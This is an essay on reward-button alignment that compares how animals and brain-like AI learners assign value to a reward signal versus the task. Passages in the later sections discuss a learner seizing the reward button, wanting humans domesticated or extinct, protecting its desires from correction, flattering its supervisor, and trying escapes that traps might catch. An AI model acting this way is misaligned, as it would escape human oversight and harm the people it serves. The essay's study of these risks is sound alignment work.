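Even if a clever robot can identify which events matter, that knowledge may not control how it assigns credit. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) told 504 people that an option's colour determined its chance of reward and that its position on the screen was random. Everyone had to pass a quiz on this before starting. Some heard a story in which a wizard buys coloured leaves and the wind determines where they land.

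The researchers looked at trials where both colours differed from those in the trial before, so the last outcome should have made no difference. Depending on their instructions, people chose the same side again 47% or 48% of the time after a reward and 43% or 44% after no reward. They had therefore given some credit to the side. In a second experiment, 158 people practised for three days, and the habit didn't fade.

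In a third experiment, position determined the reward and colour didn't, but people needed the colours to see which positions were available. This time they credited colour. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for simple links between the reward and whatever was on screen when it appeared. Ben-Artzi and colleagues conclude that people automatically credit the features they use in making a choice.

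If a brain-like learner works the same way, this helps the task, because the robot uses wrappers and bins to decide what to do, while the supervisor's hand usually plays no part in the decision. Some credit would also go to incidental details, such as which gripper the robot used. Telling the robot that the button is only a means of giving feedback wouldn't stop the press from gaining value.

Byrnes thinks a mind can't directly control its credit assignment but can probably influence it indirectly, much as people can make themselves cry by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. A robot that wanted to keep caring about trash could deliberately think about trash whenever the supervisor walked towards the button. Ben-Artzi and colleagues told their participants to ignore something, which may be harder than thinking about something else.

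### A loud noise after the choice

Attention can also return to a past event. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes experiments in which Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas (1979) had rats choose between two sides of a maze and wait for their food. In the first, the researchers picked up each rat right after its choice, whether correct or not, and kept it elsewhere for a minute. They then returned it to the start of the maze, where it got food if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned very well despite the delay.

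In another experiment, the rats waited two minutes between the choice and the food. Just after the choice, some rats were handled, some saw a two-second light, and some heard a two-second burst of noise. All of these groups learned, while a group with no such event did not. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that a surprising event makes the rat search its memory for a cause. The rat finds the choice it has just made, which makes that choice easier to recall when the food comes, a process they called marking.

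The events followed wrong choices as well as right ones, so they couldn't have worked by rewarding the right ones. General excitement doesn't explain the result either, because rats learned more slowly when the event came 30 seconds after the choice. But in a later experiment, a noise just before the choice helped as much as one just after it. A striking event may therefore also increase attention to what comes next.

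The trash robot's supervisor could ring a bell whenever the robot finished a job, however well it had done, and press the button later if she liked the result. The bell would be a poor predictor of reward, so it should gain little value of its own, but it might help the robot recall the job when the reward came. Under Byrnes's rule, the job would then get credit, because a recalled job is an active thought.

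Marking isn't dependable, though. Edgar failed to produce it in eight experiments with pigeons, then succeeded with a different procedure. He suggests that the pigeons in the failed experiments may have been too familiar with the markers, or that the lights they were choosing between already held their attention. *Function matters*, a review of research on clicker training, also specifies that a marker should be unexpected and novel, but a bell after every job would soon become expected and familiar.

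In *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement*, Williams (1991) tested four rats that chose between two levers and waited 3, 6 or 12 seconds for food. Marking every choice with a tone didn't help them, but a tone after only correct choices cut the number of trials they needed by about 70%, apparently because the tone had become rewarding through its link with food.

The supervisor's press is like the second kind of tone, since it follows only work she approves of. It should teach the robot the job quickly and become attractive in the process. *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* similarly reports that dogs trained with a signal that predicted their reward kept responding for longer once rewards stopped, which suggests that the signal had become rewarding.

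Such a signal can also take credit from the work. *Information effects on the response-reinforcer association* (Williams, 1978) reports an earlier experiment in which pigeons were trained to peck a lit key for delayed food. They pecked less when the delay was filled with a light or tone already paired with food than when it was empty. One possible reason the rats and pigeons differed is that the rats' tone indicated which of two levers was right, while the pigeons had only one key to learn about. Byrnes's plan to get the robot hooked on presses before giving it any work would put it in a position much like that of the pigeons.

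### Sweet water and noisy water

Some cues get credit because of the kind of cue they are. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water and "bright, noisy" water, which came with a light and a sound as they drank. They punished drinking with either an electric shock or X-rays that made the rats ill. As Garcia (1981) recounts, rats that got shocks avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, and rats that became ill did the reverse.

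Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the two cues, and got the same pattern. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. The original experiment lacked some important controls, according to the retrospective *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, but later research supplied them.

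This result means that the speed of learning must depend on the pairing of cue and outcome, not just on how salient the cue is. If taste were simply the more salient cue, it would have been credited for shock as well as for illness.

Byrnes suggests that a brain might produce the effect by using separate predictors, with different inputs, for nausea and for freezing in fear. If the nausea predictor receives information about tastes but not about sights and sounds, it can't learn to predict nausea from a noise, however often the two occur together.

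### Choosing what the value function can read

A builder could copy this by choosing which concepts reach the value function. In the trash room, the value function might receive concepts about wrappers, bins and floors but none about people, hands or buttons. The world model could still represent the supervisor pressing the button, and the planner could still predict it, but the press would never gain value.

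This would protect the task's value from the supervisor's mistakes. If one finished job in five went unrewarded, the task's value would stay near 0.8, rather than falling to 0 as it did when it competed with the press. The value function would be less accurate, since it couldn't predict which jobs she would miss. Byrnes makes the general point that a more accurate predictor isn't always better for the system as a whole.

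This restriction has a serious drawback, however, because a value function with no information about people would give the same score to a route around the supervisor and a route that knocks her over. The restriction also doesn't distinguish a clean floor from a floor that looks clean, since both are facts about floors.

Finding the right concepts to exclude would be difficult too. The variables in a learned world model are unlabeled, and further learning might produce a concept such as "the sort of job that gets a press", which is partly about the task and partly about the button. Byrnes vaguely imagines using interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network's internal variables represent, to find a learner's concept of reward and disconnect it from the value function. A builder would need the same tools here, and would have to keep using them as the model learned.

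With a milder bias, the value function would receive every input but learn faster about some than others. If it learns about the task at a rate of 0.3 and about the press at 0.03, and every finished job earns a press, the values settle at 0.91 for the task and 0.09 for the press. If one job in five goes unrewarded, the task still loses half its value in about 125 jobs, compared with about 45 at the rates used earlier. Experience eventually overrides this kind of bias, but it can't make up for a missing input.

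The builder might also let the learner work out what to attend to. Bramlage and Cortese (2022) turned a psychological model of attention-weighted learning into an artificial neural network, using the self-attention mechanism found in modern language models. But a learner that attends to whatever best predicts reward would likely attend to the button.

### Rats steered by remote control

A real experiment came close to rewarding an animal with a button it couldn't see. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu, Hawley and colleagues (2002) put electrodes into rats' brains and strapped a small stimulator to each rat's back. Pulses to a part of the cortex that handles touch served as cues, and pulses to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres involved in reward, served as rewards. An operator could send both from up to 500 metres away (Genome Biology, 2002).

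The researchers first trained the rats in a tight figure-eight maze, rewarding correct turns. They could then guide the rats in the open. According to Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control*, the rats crossed piles of collapsed concrete and went into brightly lit, open areas that rats instinctively avoid. Science News' *Rescue Rat* reports that the work grew out of research on prostheses for paralysed people, and that the team hoped guided rats might search for survivors after earthquakes.

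The experiment shows that a distant person with a reward button can control an animal's movements in detail, even against its usual fears. The rats presumably didn't know the operator existed, so they can't have wanted her to press the button. A rat that felt a touch on its left might have turned left because it had come to like turning left, because it wanted the next pulse of stimulation, or out of habit, without wanting anything.

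The rewards for moving forward are even harder to interpret. The operator used them to keep the rats moving, and a pulse that makes an animal more active could do that without making it value any particular place. Talwar told Clarke, in *Here come the Ratbots*, that the rats were "not zombies" and behaved like any others when they weren't wearing their backpacks. Any of these accounts would lead us to expect that, because without the backpack the rats had no cues to follow and no pulses to earn.

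To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to separate the turn from the stimulation. She could teach a guided rat, in another cage, that pressing a lever delivers the same pulse, then put the lever on the rat's right and give it the touch that means "turn left". A rat that liked turning left for its own sake, or did it from habit, should go left, and a rat that wanted the pulse should go right. But a rat that went right might have come to want the lever itself.

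## Whether value settles on the act of pressing or on the button

A rat that runs to a reward lever may want what pressing it brings, or may just want the lever. A reward button raises the same question, because each press is both an act by the supervisor and an event that happens to the button, and the robot has always encountered the two together. If it learns about both at the same rate, each ends up with half the value, and its behaviour in the trash room doesn't show how it would respond to either one alone.

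Each idea can also be narrower or broader. The table lists four concepts that were all active at every reward in training. For each one, it shows how a learner that valued only that concept would evaluate situations that never came up in training.

| Situation | "She chooses to press" | "A person presses" | "The button goes down" | "The button is there" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot presses the button all day | No appeal | No appeal | Appeals | Adds nothing |
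| Somebody forces her to press | No appeal | Appeals | Appeals | Adds nothing |
| The learner builds ten more wired buttons and leaves them alone | No appeal | No appeal | No appeal | Appeals if any such button counts |
| The learner locks the button in a safe, where nobody can press it | No appeal | No appeal | No appeal | Appeals |

Byrnes declines to predict which of these options would appeal to a learner, since they are all unlike its training. The answer matters to people because only a learner that values a person's pressing has a reason to keep anyone around. In *Reward button alignment*, he suggests that a learner with enough power might hope for human extinction, or might "domesticate" humans into a species of eager button pressers. He thinks the scheme carries very little risk of astronomical suffering, but one reader, who pictured 10⁴⁰ people forced to press buttons, questioned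 this.

Experience could shift value from the supervisor to the button, because the reward function responds to the button no matter what pushes it. Suppose "she presses" and "the button goes down" are each worth 0.5, and a machine pushes the button once. The robot predicts 0.5 and gets 1, so with a step size of one half, "the button goes down" rises to 0.75. When the supervisor next presses, the robot predicts 1.25 and gets 1, so both concepts lose 0.125. "She presses" is now worth 0.375, and it loses another quarter of its value each time this pair of events recurs. An unwired button loses value because pressing it produces no reward, but a machine that presses the real button produces the full reward, so a learner that tries the machine comes to need the supervisor less.

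A builder could reverse this drift with a button that works only for the supervisor's fingerprint. The learner's own presses would then bring no reward, and value would move to the concept "she presses" at the same rate. However, the button would also work if her finger were forced onto it, so experience would still give the learner no reason to prefer a voluntary press to a forced one.

If the button is bolted to the wall, "the button is there" is the weakest of the four concepts because the button, like the lamp, is in view for hours without any reward. If the supervisor kept the button in her pocket and took it out only to press it, the sight of it would predict reward almost perfectly.

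### Rats that gnaw the lever

Experiments with rats show how attractive an object that signals reward can become. A lever slides into the cage for eight seconds, then withdraws, and food drops into a nearby tray. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats still run to the lever each time it appears, while others go to the tray and wait. Both groups tend to chew and bite whichever of the two they approach.

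*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations to move around either a lot or a little in a new place. The active line went to the lever and the quiet line to the tray. Both learned their response at the same speed, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for each. The rats could then poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Both lines did this more than control rats that had received levers and food at unrelated times, but the effect was larger in the lever-directed line, for which the lever itself had become worth working for.

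The two lines also differed in dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Over six days of training, the lever-directed rats came to release more dopamine when the lever appeared and less when the food came, which matches the prediction-error account. In the tray-directed rats, the food kept triggering dopamine throughout. Ordinary rats from outside both lines showed the same two patterns.

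Flagel and colleagues also gave some rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of approach while it was active. In an eighth session without it, the tray-directed rats went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug, whereas the lever-directed rats behaved as if they had learned nothing. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed specifically to make a cue attractive, and isn't a universal teaching signal. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, also argues that the evidence fits this view better than a pure prediction-error account. But the claim that tray-directed learning needs no dopamine is probably too strong, because *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* (2019) found that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response.

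Both lines of rats had the same training, which makes the result awkward for a builder. Even someone who knew the exact training schedule couldn't have predicted which rats would want the lever without knowing something about the rats. The experiment compares an object that signals food with the place where the food arrives. No rat watched anyone press anything, so the experiment doesn't settle whether value attaches more readily to an object than to an act.

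### Values for things and values for situations

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, explain the two kinds of rat with a model that has two learning systems. One system learns what each action leads to and works out the quickest way to the food, which is to go to the tray and wait when the lever appears. This system assigns value to whole situations, such as "the lever is out and I am beside the tray".

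The other system keeps a single value for each thing the rat attends to. The tray has one value, which the rat uses and revises whenever it deals with the tray, whether or not the lever is out. A prediction error changes only the value of the thing the rat is attending to.

The lever becomes more attractive than the tray because the tray is always there, and a rat sometimes checks it between feedings and finds it empty. Suppose each feeding moves the tray's value halfway to 1 and each empty check halves it. With one empty check between feedings, the tray's value just before the next feeding settles at about 0.33, and with two it settles at about 0.14. The lever appears only when food is coming, so its value climbs towards 1.

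The model adds the outputs of the two systems, with a weight that differs between rats. Rats that give most weight to the values of things go to the lever, those that give most weight to situations go to the tray, and those in between do some of each. The model also explains why food kept triggering dopamine in the tray-directed rats. They keep checking the tray when it is empty, which lowers its value, so the food is always a little better than they expect.

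When Lesaint and colleagues replaced the values of things with ordinary learned values for whole situations, the model could no longer reproduce the behaviour of lever-directed rats, because both systems came to favour the tray. That is good evidence for separate values, although the researchers already knew these results when they designed the model, and they fitted its settings to each group of rats. The model also makes predictions beyond these results. Shorter gaps between feedings should leave less time for checking the empty tray and so make the tray more attractive, and earlier studies had found less lever approach when the gaps were short.

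A button on the wall is like the tray in this respect, and a button in the supervisor's pocket is like the lever. A supervisor who doesn't want the robot to value the button should therefore leave it in plain view all day. The press keeps its value, because it still happens only when reward is coming.

The attraction can be so strong that an animal loses its reward. In negative automaintenance, a key lights up before food arrives, but pecking the key cancels the food. Pigeons often peck it anyway. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* applies the same kind of model to them, in which the lit key has its own value. A robot with a similar attachment might hover so close to the button that the supervisor couldn't reach it. Since this would prevent presses, an attraction to the button itself would explain the behaviour better than a desire for presses.

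### A light with no food behind it

Food complicates the comparison with a reward button, which delivers only a signal. In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) used a laser to activate rats' dopamine neurons directly instead of giving food. They presented a light and a tone together for seven seconds, 25 times per session, and activated the neurons during the last five seconds of each presentation. They targeted the ventral tegmental area in some rats and the neighbouring substantia nigra in others.

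Both groups soon began to move when the light came on, before the laser started. The tegmental rats went up to the light. The nigra rats moved faster, but they ran in circles and showed no particular interest in the light. When the researchers later let the rats press a lever to turn on the light and tone without the laser, only the tegmental rats pressed it. Yet both groups worked about equally hard for the stimulation itself.

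In rats, a meaningless light became either something to seek or just a trigger for running about, depending on which neurons the reward pulse reached. This depended on pairing the light with the pulse, since rats that got the same cues and stimulation at separate times didn't respond to either. If a brain-like learner has similar divisions, its builder can't predict whether the button will attract it without knowing which parts of the learner receive the reward signal, even if reward follows each press.

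*From Prediction to Action* (Fraser, Pribut and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating an act from an object, using the same two groups of neurons. Rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. The researchers then raised the lever by 8 centimetres, so that the rats had to rear up to reach it, and turned off the stimulation so that it couldn't teach the new movement. With the lever in its usual place and the stimulation off, the two groups pressed about equally. With the lever raised, pressing fell much further in the nigra group, while the tegmental group found new movements to reach it.

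The nigra rats seem to have learned a movement, while the tegmental rats seem to have learned that the lever was worth reaching. Other tests fit this. When the lever withdrew for 12 seconds after every press, the nigra rats became much slower to press it again, but the tegmental rats did not. The tegmental rats were also much better at learning to press a second lever to bring out the first. Fraser and colleagues compare the tegmental neurons to the part of a learning program that trains its value estimates, and the nigra neurons to the part that trains its choice of actions.

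In these experiments the rat performs the act itself, whereas the trash robot watches someone else press the button. A robot that had learned only a movement of its own would be indifferent to what the supervisor's hand did. But if the robot could press the button itself, moving the button slightly up the wall would be an easy way to test whether it had learned a habit or a desire.

### Poker chips and points

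A button press resembles money in that people want it for what follows. Researchers have long studied tokens, objects that an animal can earn and later exchange. In the 1930s John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that dispensed grapes, and the chimpanzees would then work to earn chips. Timothy Hackenberg, who has reviewed this research, treats tokens as rewards that an animal learns to value. A chimpanzee that works for chips could want them purely as a means. Wolfe's chimpanzees generally preferred chips they could exchange to chips they could not, and when they could exchange one colour for food and another for water, they tended to choose according to whether they were hungry or thirsty. This suggests that they kept track of what they could get for each colour.

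People sometimes pursue a token instead of the reward it buys. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered people a choice between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most chose the short task. For another group, the short task earned 60 points, which could be exchanged for vanilla, and the longer one earned 100 points, which could be exchanged for pistachio. Many more people in this group chose the longer task, even though the points had no other use and people generally liked vanilla better.

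These people may not have wanted points as an end. More points can usually be exchanged for something better, so they may have followed a sensible rule of thumb without checking whether it applied. The mistake would look the same either way. A supervisor could run a similar test by offering the robot a choice between one press that delivers a reward of 1 and three presses that deliver 0.2 each. If the robot understood the terms and still took the three presses, it would be choosing by the number of presses rather than the total reward.

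Bostrom proposed controlling an AI through its attachment to tokens. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which its builders generate beforehand and can destroy if the AI tries to seize them. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next string, that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk, and that an AI that loses a string gets no more. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and rebellion at most 0.98, even if a successful rebel gets everything. An AI that always maximizes would cooperate even for this tiny margin.

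Such an AI couldn't guess the numbers, so a robot presser or a home-made button wouldn't help it. Byrnes thinks the basic idea could work for a learner that acquires its goals through reward, but would be only slightly better than a button on a wall. Training would also bring back the original difficulty, because a learner that received each string from the supervisor's hand might come to value the string, the handing over, or the supervisor's arrival with an envelope.

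### Spoiling the reward

Spoiling the reward separates habits from goal-directed actions, and it can also show whether an animal wants a cue only as a means to the reward. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, used this method with 48 rats, which had learned that a lever came before a drink of sugar water. Away from the lever, half the rats drank sugar water and then received an injection that made them ill. The other half got the same injection a day before their sugar water, so they had no reason to link the illness to the drink.

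Before offering any more sugar water, the researchers presented the lever again with no drink after it, so that no rat could learn during the test that the lever now led to something unpleasant. When they offered the drink an hour or more later, the first group hardly touched it. During the lever test, these rats had gone to the tray less than before, but they hadn't gone to the lever less. Nearly all of this drop came from the more tray-directed rats. It seems that approaching the tray depended on wanting the drink, while the lever kept value after the drink lost its appeal. The division between the two kinds of rat was rough, since every rat went to the tray to some extent. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* (2020) found the same pattern in adult rats.

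The lever's value is not fully independent of the reward's. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens* (2023), researchers paired the reward with illness four or five times, in the same chamber where they later tested the rats. The rats then approached both the lever and the tray much less. So when the illness happened only once and in a different place, the lever-directed rats may have known what the lever led to but not applied that knowledge. *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway* (2022) is consistent with this, since silencing one connection in the brain made lever approach sensitive to the value of the food.

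Dopamine responses can change quickly too. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), after rats ate freely for half an hour, their dopamine response to a food cue was immediately smaller, without further training. Keiflin, Pribut and colleagues found in *Ventral Tegmental Dopamine Neurons Participate in Reward Identity Predictions* (2018) that when activating tegmental neurons helped rats learn a cue for sugar, the rats stopped responding to the cue once the sugar lost its value. So the neurons that made a bare light attractive in Saunders and colleagues' experiment can also support learning about a particular outcome when one follows the cue.

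Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues note in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) that tray-directed rats spend more time on the lever as training continues. A robot that at first valued what the button does might similarly come to value the button more after thousands of presses, although nobody has tested this in a machine.

This test is hard to run with a reward button because the robot can't fall ill from a reward signal or get full of it. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice pressing a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons didn't slow down when they were full, unlike mice pressing for food. An experimenter would have to break the link between pressing and reward instead. She could let the robot watch her disconnect the button, check that it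 expected no more reward from presses, and then offer it a press in exchange for a small job. A robot that wanted presses only as a means to reward would refuse. If it did the job, she could next offer a press made by a machine, and then the button itself to keep. She would have to make these offers to separate copies of the robot, because every unrewarded press would lower the value she was trying to measure.

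## How it matters when the learner finds out where its reward comes from

Watching the supervisor disconnect the button would mean nothing to a robot that didn't know what the button did. If she had always hidden her presses, the robot might have put trash away for years without knowing that a button existed. It might instead have understood the button before its first reward, or worked it out halfway through training. The robot could do the same jobs and get the same rewards in all three cases, yet end up wanting different things.

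A reward can attach value only to concepts that the learner has and is thinking about, so knowing about the button early affects which concepts gain value. If the learner finds out later, this can affect only how it acts on the values it already has, at least until more rewards arrive. The table shows what each view predicts. Some entries come directly from people who hold the view, and others follow from their arguments.

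| Where value goes | Understands the button before its first reward | Works it out during training | Hears about it once its values have formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press | Wants the press, if it can see it | Wants the task at first, and may come to want the press | Goes on wanting the task until it has experienced some presses |
| The task | Mostly wants the task, though thoughts about reward may gain value too | Wants the task and has a reason to protect that desire | Wants the task and declines to press |
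| Her approval | Wants her approval from early on, because it can already guess what she will think | Moves from the task to her approval as it learns what she overlooks | Keeps its old desires, but now knows whose judgement it was predicting |
| The reward signal | Pursues reward from the start | Tests where reward comes from, then pursues the source | Reinterprets its past rewards and pursues the source at once |

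People disagree most about the last column. Some expect that finding out where its reward comes from will redirect the learner immediately, while others expect it to change very little.

### Two pieces of advice about the button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner hopes the AI won't come to want the reward button, and he advises keeping the button away until the AI can foresee the effects of pressing it. A footnote compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the children can understand addiction. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes explains how to make an AI want the button to be pressed, but he also recommends that understanding come first, with the learner taught about the world before the pressing starts.

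Turner's and Byrnes's advice doesn't conflict, because Turner is restricting the AI's own access to the button and Byrnes is scheduling the supervisor's presses. By the time Turner's AI can reach the button, many rewards have strengthened its thoughts about trash. It therefore has a desire to protect, and it can refuse to press the button because it foresees how pressing would change that desire. Byrnes's learner has an almost empty value function when the presses begin. It understands the press clearly enough for the reward to credit that concept, but this understanding gives it no reason to avoid being rewarded.

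A supervisor could follow both pieces of advice by teaching the robot about the world, pressing the button in plain view, and keeping the button out of the robot's reach. On Byrnes's account, the robot would come to want button presses and would then use its foresight to protect that desire.

Turner's advice therefore favors the task only if the robot starts to value the task before it gains much foresight. That may be hard to arrange, because a robot that understands rooms, bins and people well enough to want a clean floor, rather than some cruder pattern, may also understand enough to guess that somebody is rewarding it.

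### Finding out halfway through

The learning rule gives a rough idea of how long the task needs to gain value. Suppose the robot learns about the task at a rate of 0.1 and about the press at 0.3, as before, and every job earns a reward of 1. The supervisor hides her presses for some number of jobs. Once the robot starts to see them, the task and the press share whatever value is left to learn.

| Jobs rewarded before the robot notices the press | Final value of the task | Final value of the press |
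|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The press loses most of its advantage if the robot notices it even ten jobs late. This is an example of blocking, but under ideal conditions. Animals don't always show blocking, and once the supervisor makes mistakes, value shifts from the task to the press even if the robot noticed the press late.

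Discovery may also be gradual. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue expects a clever learner to eventually find a way to observe its reward signal, or something close to it. The optimist replies that the learner would choose not to look. If a signal in your brain came half a second before every reward, watching it in real time would make you want that signal very badly, and you might avoid watching it for the same reason you avoid addictive drugs.

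That reply requires the learner to have foresight before it stumbles on the signal. The optimist therefore hopes that the supervisor can reward almost perfectly until the learner is wise enough to protect good desires by itself. The supervisor could set traps, such as a fake chance to escape onto the internet, because a weak learner couldn't tell a fake chance from a real one.

The pessimist agrees that traps might catch escape attempts, but points out that the supervisor would also have to catch all flattery and every convenient omission. If she missed some, then by the time the learner became wise it would already have a taste for behaviour she doesn't notice, and it would use its foresight to protect that taste. The same objection applies if the learner can edit its own program and switch off further changes to its desires. The optimist accepts this. The pessimist's argument is strongest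 when the trash robot's jobs are hard to check, since a supervisor who inspects the whole floor might well reward the first fifty jobs almost perfectly.

### The person behind the mirror

The dialogue also considers a learner that finds out late. In a second version of the cloud story, the person who has secretly been rewarding you for looking at wispy clouds comes out from behind the mirror and tells you about the device in your brain and its button. The optimist is certain that you wouldn't immediately stop wanting to look at clouds and, with less confidence, suggests that you might never stop. The optimist also says you wouldn't want to grab the button, or at least wouldn't want only that.

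The pessimist answers with a story about a smoker who has never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend explains that they are cheaper and healthier than cigarettes and just as satisfying in every way, and the smoker fully believes this. The friend then offers to replace the smoker's cigarettes with e-cigarettes forever, and the pessimist expects the smoker to accept. Likewise, the pessimist thinks a learner that finds out about the reward button should see that the button offers everything its work offered, and take control of it.

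When the optimist asks how this would happen step by step, the pessimist describes the world model as a network of linked concepts, some of which have value. Smoking has links to a taste, a smell and a feeling of calm. The friend's news creates an "e-cigarette" concept with equally strong links to all three, plus links to good health and saving money. The plan to switch therefore scores higher, although the smoker has never tried an e-cigarette.

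The optimist objects that the smoker may also value smoking a real cigarette, which an e-cigarette can't provide. Suppose the taste and smell are worth 0.5 to the smoker, the calm 0.3, and the cigarette being real 0.2, so that smoking is worth 1. An e-cigarette that gives the same taste, smell and calm, plus 0.1 for health and savings, is worth 0.9, so the smoker refuses it. If the cigarette being real were worth only 0.05, smoking would be worth 0.85 and the smoker would switch. The story seems convincing because most of us assume that smokers care little about whether the cigarette is real.

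The optimist adds that pressing a reward button looks and feels nothing like being helpful, so the two plans have even less in common than two kinds of cigarette. In the trash room, the plan to press the button doesn't involve a bin, a wrapper or a clean floor. The only thing the robot values that this plan might share with tidying is the feeling that comes with reward, if the robot has a concept of that feeling. A robot that mostly valued that feeling might go for the button as soon as it heard about it, while one that mostly valued a clean floor would not.

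The pessimist also argues more broadly that new beliefs change desires. You want your wallet to be full of money, but once you have seen that it is empty, you don't keep opening it in the hope of finding some. After beliefs change, old plans bring different consequences to mind. The pessimist thinks that an urge which no longer fits your beliefs is brief and won't determine a carefully considered decision. The optimist replies that a brief urge still has some influence, and that the pessimist has only assumed that other desires will outweigh it.

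The pessimist is right that new information alone can change a decision, as the sign beside the poisoned brownies did. But information about the button will change the robot's decisions only if it relates to something the robot already values.

An AI could have a reason to take control of the reward button that has nothing to do with wanting reward. A reader of Byrnes pointed out that an AI playing a video game will avoid an attack that would use up its last hit points, even if it has never lost that way, because it wants to win. Similarly, a robot that wanted clean floors might try to take control of the button to protect its desires, as Pope expected. Byrnes agreed that an AI with preferences about future outcomes would want to do this, other things being equal.

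### Reading about cocaine

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident it would give him very intense feelings, and he has read neuroscience papers about how it acts on the brain, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it. He concludes that credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience of a reward and hardly at all to hearsay.

Hearsay is enough in the e-cigarette story because the smoker has already enjoyed everything the friend promises and only learns of a new way to get it. But Byrnes has never felt what cocaine would make him feel, so his value function has nothing to attach to the description.

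A robot trained with hidden presses falls between the smoker and Byrnes. Like the smoker, it has received the reward thousands of times. But it may never have formed a concept of receiving it, in which case a description of the button will affect it as little as the papers affected Byrnes. A builder who wants late discovery to be harmless should therefore worry about whether the robot can notice its own rewards, as well as whether it can see the button.

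Hearing about a reward can also lead a learner to try it for reasons other than craving it. People taking a drug for the first time can't crave it yet, but they may be curious or want to please their friends. A robot with a curiosity drive might press the button once to see what happens, and it would then have experienced the reward instead of only hearing about it.

### Changing a cue's value after the fact

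People and animals sometimes change their response to one cue after learning something new about a different one, which psychologists call retrospective revaluation. The argument so far doesn't account for this, because it relies on stored values staying the same when the learner gets new information.

David Shanks (1985), in *Forward and Backward Blocking in Human Contingency Judgement*, had people play a video game in which they fired shells at tanks crossing a minefield, so either a shell or a mine could blow up a tank. Some players first saw tanks blow up when both were possible causes, and later learned how dangerous the mines were by themselves. They judged the shells to be less effective than other players did, although they had seen no new evidence about the shells. This is called backward blocking because the evidence about the competing cause came second.

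In *A Nonassociative Aspect of Overshadowing*, Michael Kaufman and Robert Bolles (1981) found a change in the opposite direction in rats. They paired a noise and a light with shock, and the noise overshadowed the light. When they then presented the noise repeatedly without shock, the rats came to fear the light more. The rats had apparently learned some connection between the light and shock, but the noise had kept it from showing in their behavior.

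This effect isn't dependable. Peter Holland (1999) tested for the same recovery in rats that had learned about food and didn't find it. Ralph Miller and Helena Matute (1996) proposed that a cue resists backward blocking once it signals something that matters to the animal, such as food or pain. They found backward blocking in rats when the cues had first predicted something unimportant. If they are right, a press or a finished task that has long preceded reward may be hard to revalue.

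The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce revaluation, because it changes the values only of cues that are present. Samuel Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, describes a learner that can. It keeps track of how uncertain it is about each value, and of how its uncertainties are related. Its rule is roughly:

change in a cue's value = prediction error × covariance of that value with the predicted reward ÷ (variance of the predicted reward + noise)

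Suppose the robot has always seen the finished task and the button press together. Its experience establishes that their values add up to 1 but not how to divide that total, so it assigns 0.5 to each. Each value has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is −0.5 because if one is worth more, the other must be worth less. The reward noise has a variance of 0.5. The supervisor now presses the button when the robot hasn't done any work, and a reward of 1 arrives. The robot predicted 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The press's value rises by half the error, to 0.75, and the task's value falls by the same amount, to 0.25, even though the robot didn't do the task this time.

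| Presses with no finished task | If each brings reward: task and press | If none brings reward: task and press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 and 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

A supervisor who had let the robot see her press the button could therefore move value back to the task by secretly disconnecting the button and then pressing it. If the robot knew the button was disconnected, that would explain the missing reward, and the robot might learn nothing from it.

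The result is different if she hid the press from the beginning. The robot then learned the task's value without any competing cue, and is sure of it. When it later finds out that presses bring reward, the press can gain value without the task losing any. On Gershman's account, hiding the press therefore makes the task's value both higher and harder to undo. A clever robot might get round this by going back over its memories and adding the presses it never saw. The task's value would then be open to doubt, as it would have been if the press had always been visible.

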